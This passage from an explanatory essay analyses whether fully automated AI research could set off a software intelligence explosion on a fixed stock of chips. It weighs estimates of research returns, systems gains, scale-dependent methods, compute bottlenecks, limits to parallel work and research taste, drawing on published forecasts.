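| Forethought, 2017–2025, compute held at 10¹⁸ operations | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Small-scale test of newer text and recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The two highest values come from periods when training runs were growing quickly, and the two lowest come from comparisons at constant compute. An explosion on fixed chips depends on progress at constant compute, so the low values are closer to the right measure. But they come from small models and leave out reinforcement learning. The staffing figure also covers only the years since late 2022. If staff grew more slowly before that, the last two values should be higher.

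Some published models also rest on guesses. A reader commenting on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) objects that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli instead treats the share of research tasks AI can do separately from its efficiency at those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the same compute is spread over more work. An explosion therefore requires both the share and the efficiency to increase quickly.

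Tadepalli finds that AI is learning new tasks fast enough. METR measures task length by how long a task takes people, and the length at which a model succeeds half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half of all research, two doublings would reduce their share to 8%. But the calculation uses METR's 96 well-defined test tasks, and real research includes many open-ended ones.

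Slow efficiency progress is the more likely obstacle to an explosion. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he says this figure is not a probability because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

### If agents deliver only systems gains

If agents contribute only faster kernels and other systems work, a company that starts at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5. That equals ten months of progress if software normally improves threefold a year, or about five months if it improves tenfold. More AI researchers would help the company reach this limit sooner but couldn't raise it.

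The company's other research would also get a one-off benefit, because the same chips could run 2.5 times as many experiments and AI researchers. In the growth model, multiplying effort by 2.5 from now on eventually makes cumulative effort 2.5 times what it would have been, and efficiency 2.5^r times as high. If r is 1, this doubles the total benefit, to about 20 months of progress at the threefold rate or ten months at the tenfold rate. The number of AI researchers could increase by a factor of more than 2.5, because chips that generate text often run far below 40% utilisation.

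A forecaster could easily mistake such a step for an explosion. If agents found the whole 2.5-fold gain in two months while other progress continued at its usual rate, efficiency would triple in that time. A forecaster who extrapolated that rate would predict a gain of more than 700-fold in a year, even though the systems gains would already have run out.

Systems gains can also inflate estimates of r. Tadepalli's main source infers efficiency from the falling price of running open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Part of that fall probably comes from better kernels and ways of serving many users at once, and those gains can't continue indefinitely. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 would drop below the threshold of 1 if systems gains supplied just 7% of the measured progress.

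### If new methods keep working at any scale

Scale-invariant methods fit the growth model best. Agents can test them on small models, and the gains carry over to large ones and have no known limit. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on r.

An r below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. At the threefold annual rate, efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. Suppose full automation cuts the next doubling to about three weeks, a tenfold speedup. With r at 0.7, each later doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. Efficiency would double eight times in 21 months, a 256-fold gain, before the doublings became slower than they are today. At today's rate, the gain over the same 21 months would be sevenfold.

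By Redwood Research's rough formula, a tenfold initial speedup would require research staff to work 66 times as fast if experiment compute stayed the same. AI companies might get enough labour for this from their models. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use all this compute for research instead of serving customers.

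Such methods are in short supply. In Gundlach's breakdown, scale-invariant changes account for a factor of only 2.6 between the original Transformer and 2023, or about 1.2 a year. Automated researchers would have to find them much faster than people did, or make up the difference with better data.

### If the best methods need larger training runs

When training runs stop growing, the gains from scale-dependent methods that developers already use stop growing too. New methods of this kind also become harder to find, because agents can't test them at the sizes where they help most. A company that uses a third of its chips for a 90-day training run could do a run ten times as large on all of its chips, but it would take 300 days and leave no chips for other experiments.

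Systems work would slightly increase the gain from a new method. If the method depended on scale as strongly as the Transformer does in the first version of Gundlach's account, 2.5 times as much compute would increase its gain by a factor of only 1.4.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers an explosion less likely for this reason. He raised his estimate of software progress from 3 to 10 times a year, which roughly doubles r. But he thinks people who model an explosion credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Taking both into account, he gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold software gain within a year. He doesn't rule one out, partly because better data might get around the limit on compute.

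Forethought agrees that scale dependence reduces estimates of past progress at constant compute, but points out that it also makes past progress a worse guide to future progress. In its view, each increase in compute opens up a new pool of possible methods, and the next pool could be much richer than the last. If an intelligence explosion began when training runs used 10³² operations, automated researchers might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷.

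This argument supports uncertainty more than optimism, since a new pool of methods could just as well offer smaller gains. It also suggests that an intelligence explosion could become more likely after more years of buying chips, even if one would stall on today's chips. Gains could also come sooner, because companies reached their current scale only recently and may not have found most of the methods that work there.

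Some methods that depend on scale need a capable model rather than a large number of operations. Reinforcement learning, for example, works only on a fairly capable model, but better data or a better architecture could produce one without more compute. Methods like this would continue to appear if the number of chips stayed fixed, because each software gain could make the next method practical. Methods that work only in very large networks would stop appearing. Nobody has measured which type is more common among recent gains.

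The distinction also affects forecasts of regulation. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency triples every year at any scale, a capped run would match a current run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over four years. If efficiency at constant compute doubles only every 13 months, as Forethought calculates for small models, it would take about seven years, and the cap would hold back progress for longer than its supporters assumed.

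### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The burst of progress described above assumes that research effort grows as fast as the number of AI researchers. If they also need GPUs for experiments, a fixed stock of chips could slow their work. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a measure called the elasticity of substitution. The table uses the weights from Redwood's formula to show how much total research effort would increase with a thousand times as much labour and no extra experiment compute.

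| Elasticity | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (labour can't replace experiments) | None |
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold |
| 1 (Redwood's formula) | 45-fold |
| 2.58 | 380-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, there is a ceiling on what even unlimited labour can achieve. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

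Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the frontier model, which cost more each year as models grow. This assumption lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

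The data are too limited to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, from one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

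Both estimates could be right, each for a different kind of gain. Agents can test kernels and scale-invariant methods with little compute, so extra labour can go into choosing and designing small experiments. Scale-dependent methods need large experiments that labour can't replace.

Even the intermediate case makes an explosion much harder. With an elasticity of 1 and Redwood's weights, effort grows in proportion to S^0.55 instead of S, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the one before. With r at 0.7, the burst that began with a three-week doubling would end after a 16-fold gain in about nine months, instead of a 256-fold gain in 21 months. Progress would accelerate indefinitely only if r stayed above 1.8.

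Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This is true of an experiment that trains a model to a given ability, but not of a test that has to use as many operations as a frontier run. Chan and colleagues expect that more research could improve extrapolation from small experiments. If agents got better at predicting which methods would work at scale, they would need fewer large tests.

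### Limits to working in parallel

Adding researchers and chips can't speed up research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. Fifty successive kernel tests take 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. Fifty successive small training runs take 21 hours at 25 minutes each, and fifty frontier runs of 90 days would take 12 years. Large teams of agents can therefore exhaust the gains from kernels quickly, but they will take longer to develop methods that need large tests.

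Retraining causes a similar delay. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the fourth takes three months, about as long as a frontier training run. Companies could keep improving an existing model through post-training, or use efficiency gains to shorten each run. But if they use a doubling of efficiency to halve the length of a run, it can't also make the model more capable.

Coordination also matters, because two teams that make the same discovery add little more than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the number of researchers who can do useful work at once is limited. Better tools for dividing up and combining the work raise that limit. If the tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual model holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes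 longer, and if they improve slowly enough, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate.

Automated researchers can share code and results instantly, and new copies need no training. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In Prime Intellect's optimizer contest, even different models mostly had the same ideas. Trammell suggests measuring when extra agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups of them a problem like the NanoGPT speedrun.

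Duplicated work would also delay the speedup that Chan and colleagues forecast. Their group, which includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Davidson and Eth, calculates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. Their central estimates, averaged from Ho and Whitfill, imply that doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate any work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

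### Coding skill and research taste

Forecasts also depend on whether agents learn to choose experiments well, a skill researchers call taste, which matters most when compute is fixed. Suppose a company's GPUs can run 100 experiments a month and one idea in 30 works. Faster coding helps until the GPUs are always busy, and after that the company gets about three improvements a month. If better judgement raised the success rate to one in six, the company would get about 17 from the same chips.

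AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation of coding separately from superintelligence. In a later phase of the model, superhuman research taste speeds up progress further. The model predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it predicts smaller speedups from AI before that point.

Its dates are sensitive to parameter choices. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single parameter can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't separate taste from engineering, so it forecasts when automation will arrive but not how fast progress would be afterwards.

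Anthropic doubts that progress depends much on exceptional taste. It says breakthroughs like the Transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this. Even if Claude never develops good taste, Anthropic expects progress to compound as each researcher directs more and more of this work. If people kept only 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speedup.

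This argument is good for companies that keep buying chips, but weaker for those with a fixed supply. Incremental work that starts by scaling something up soon runs out if nothing can be made larger. Anthropic itself says that tools and resources determine how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. The argument is stronger for improving training data and reinforcement learning tasks, where agents can make many small improvements to models of the same size.

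People can also remain the bottleneck after AI does most of the work. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Progress inside a company could still be very fast. An AI developer could make its models ten times as efficient in a few months, while a hospital that wanted to use them would still have to run clinical trials and retrain its staff.
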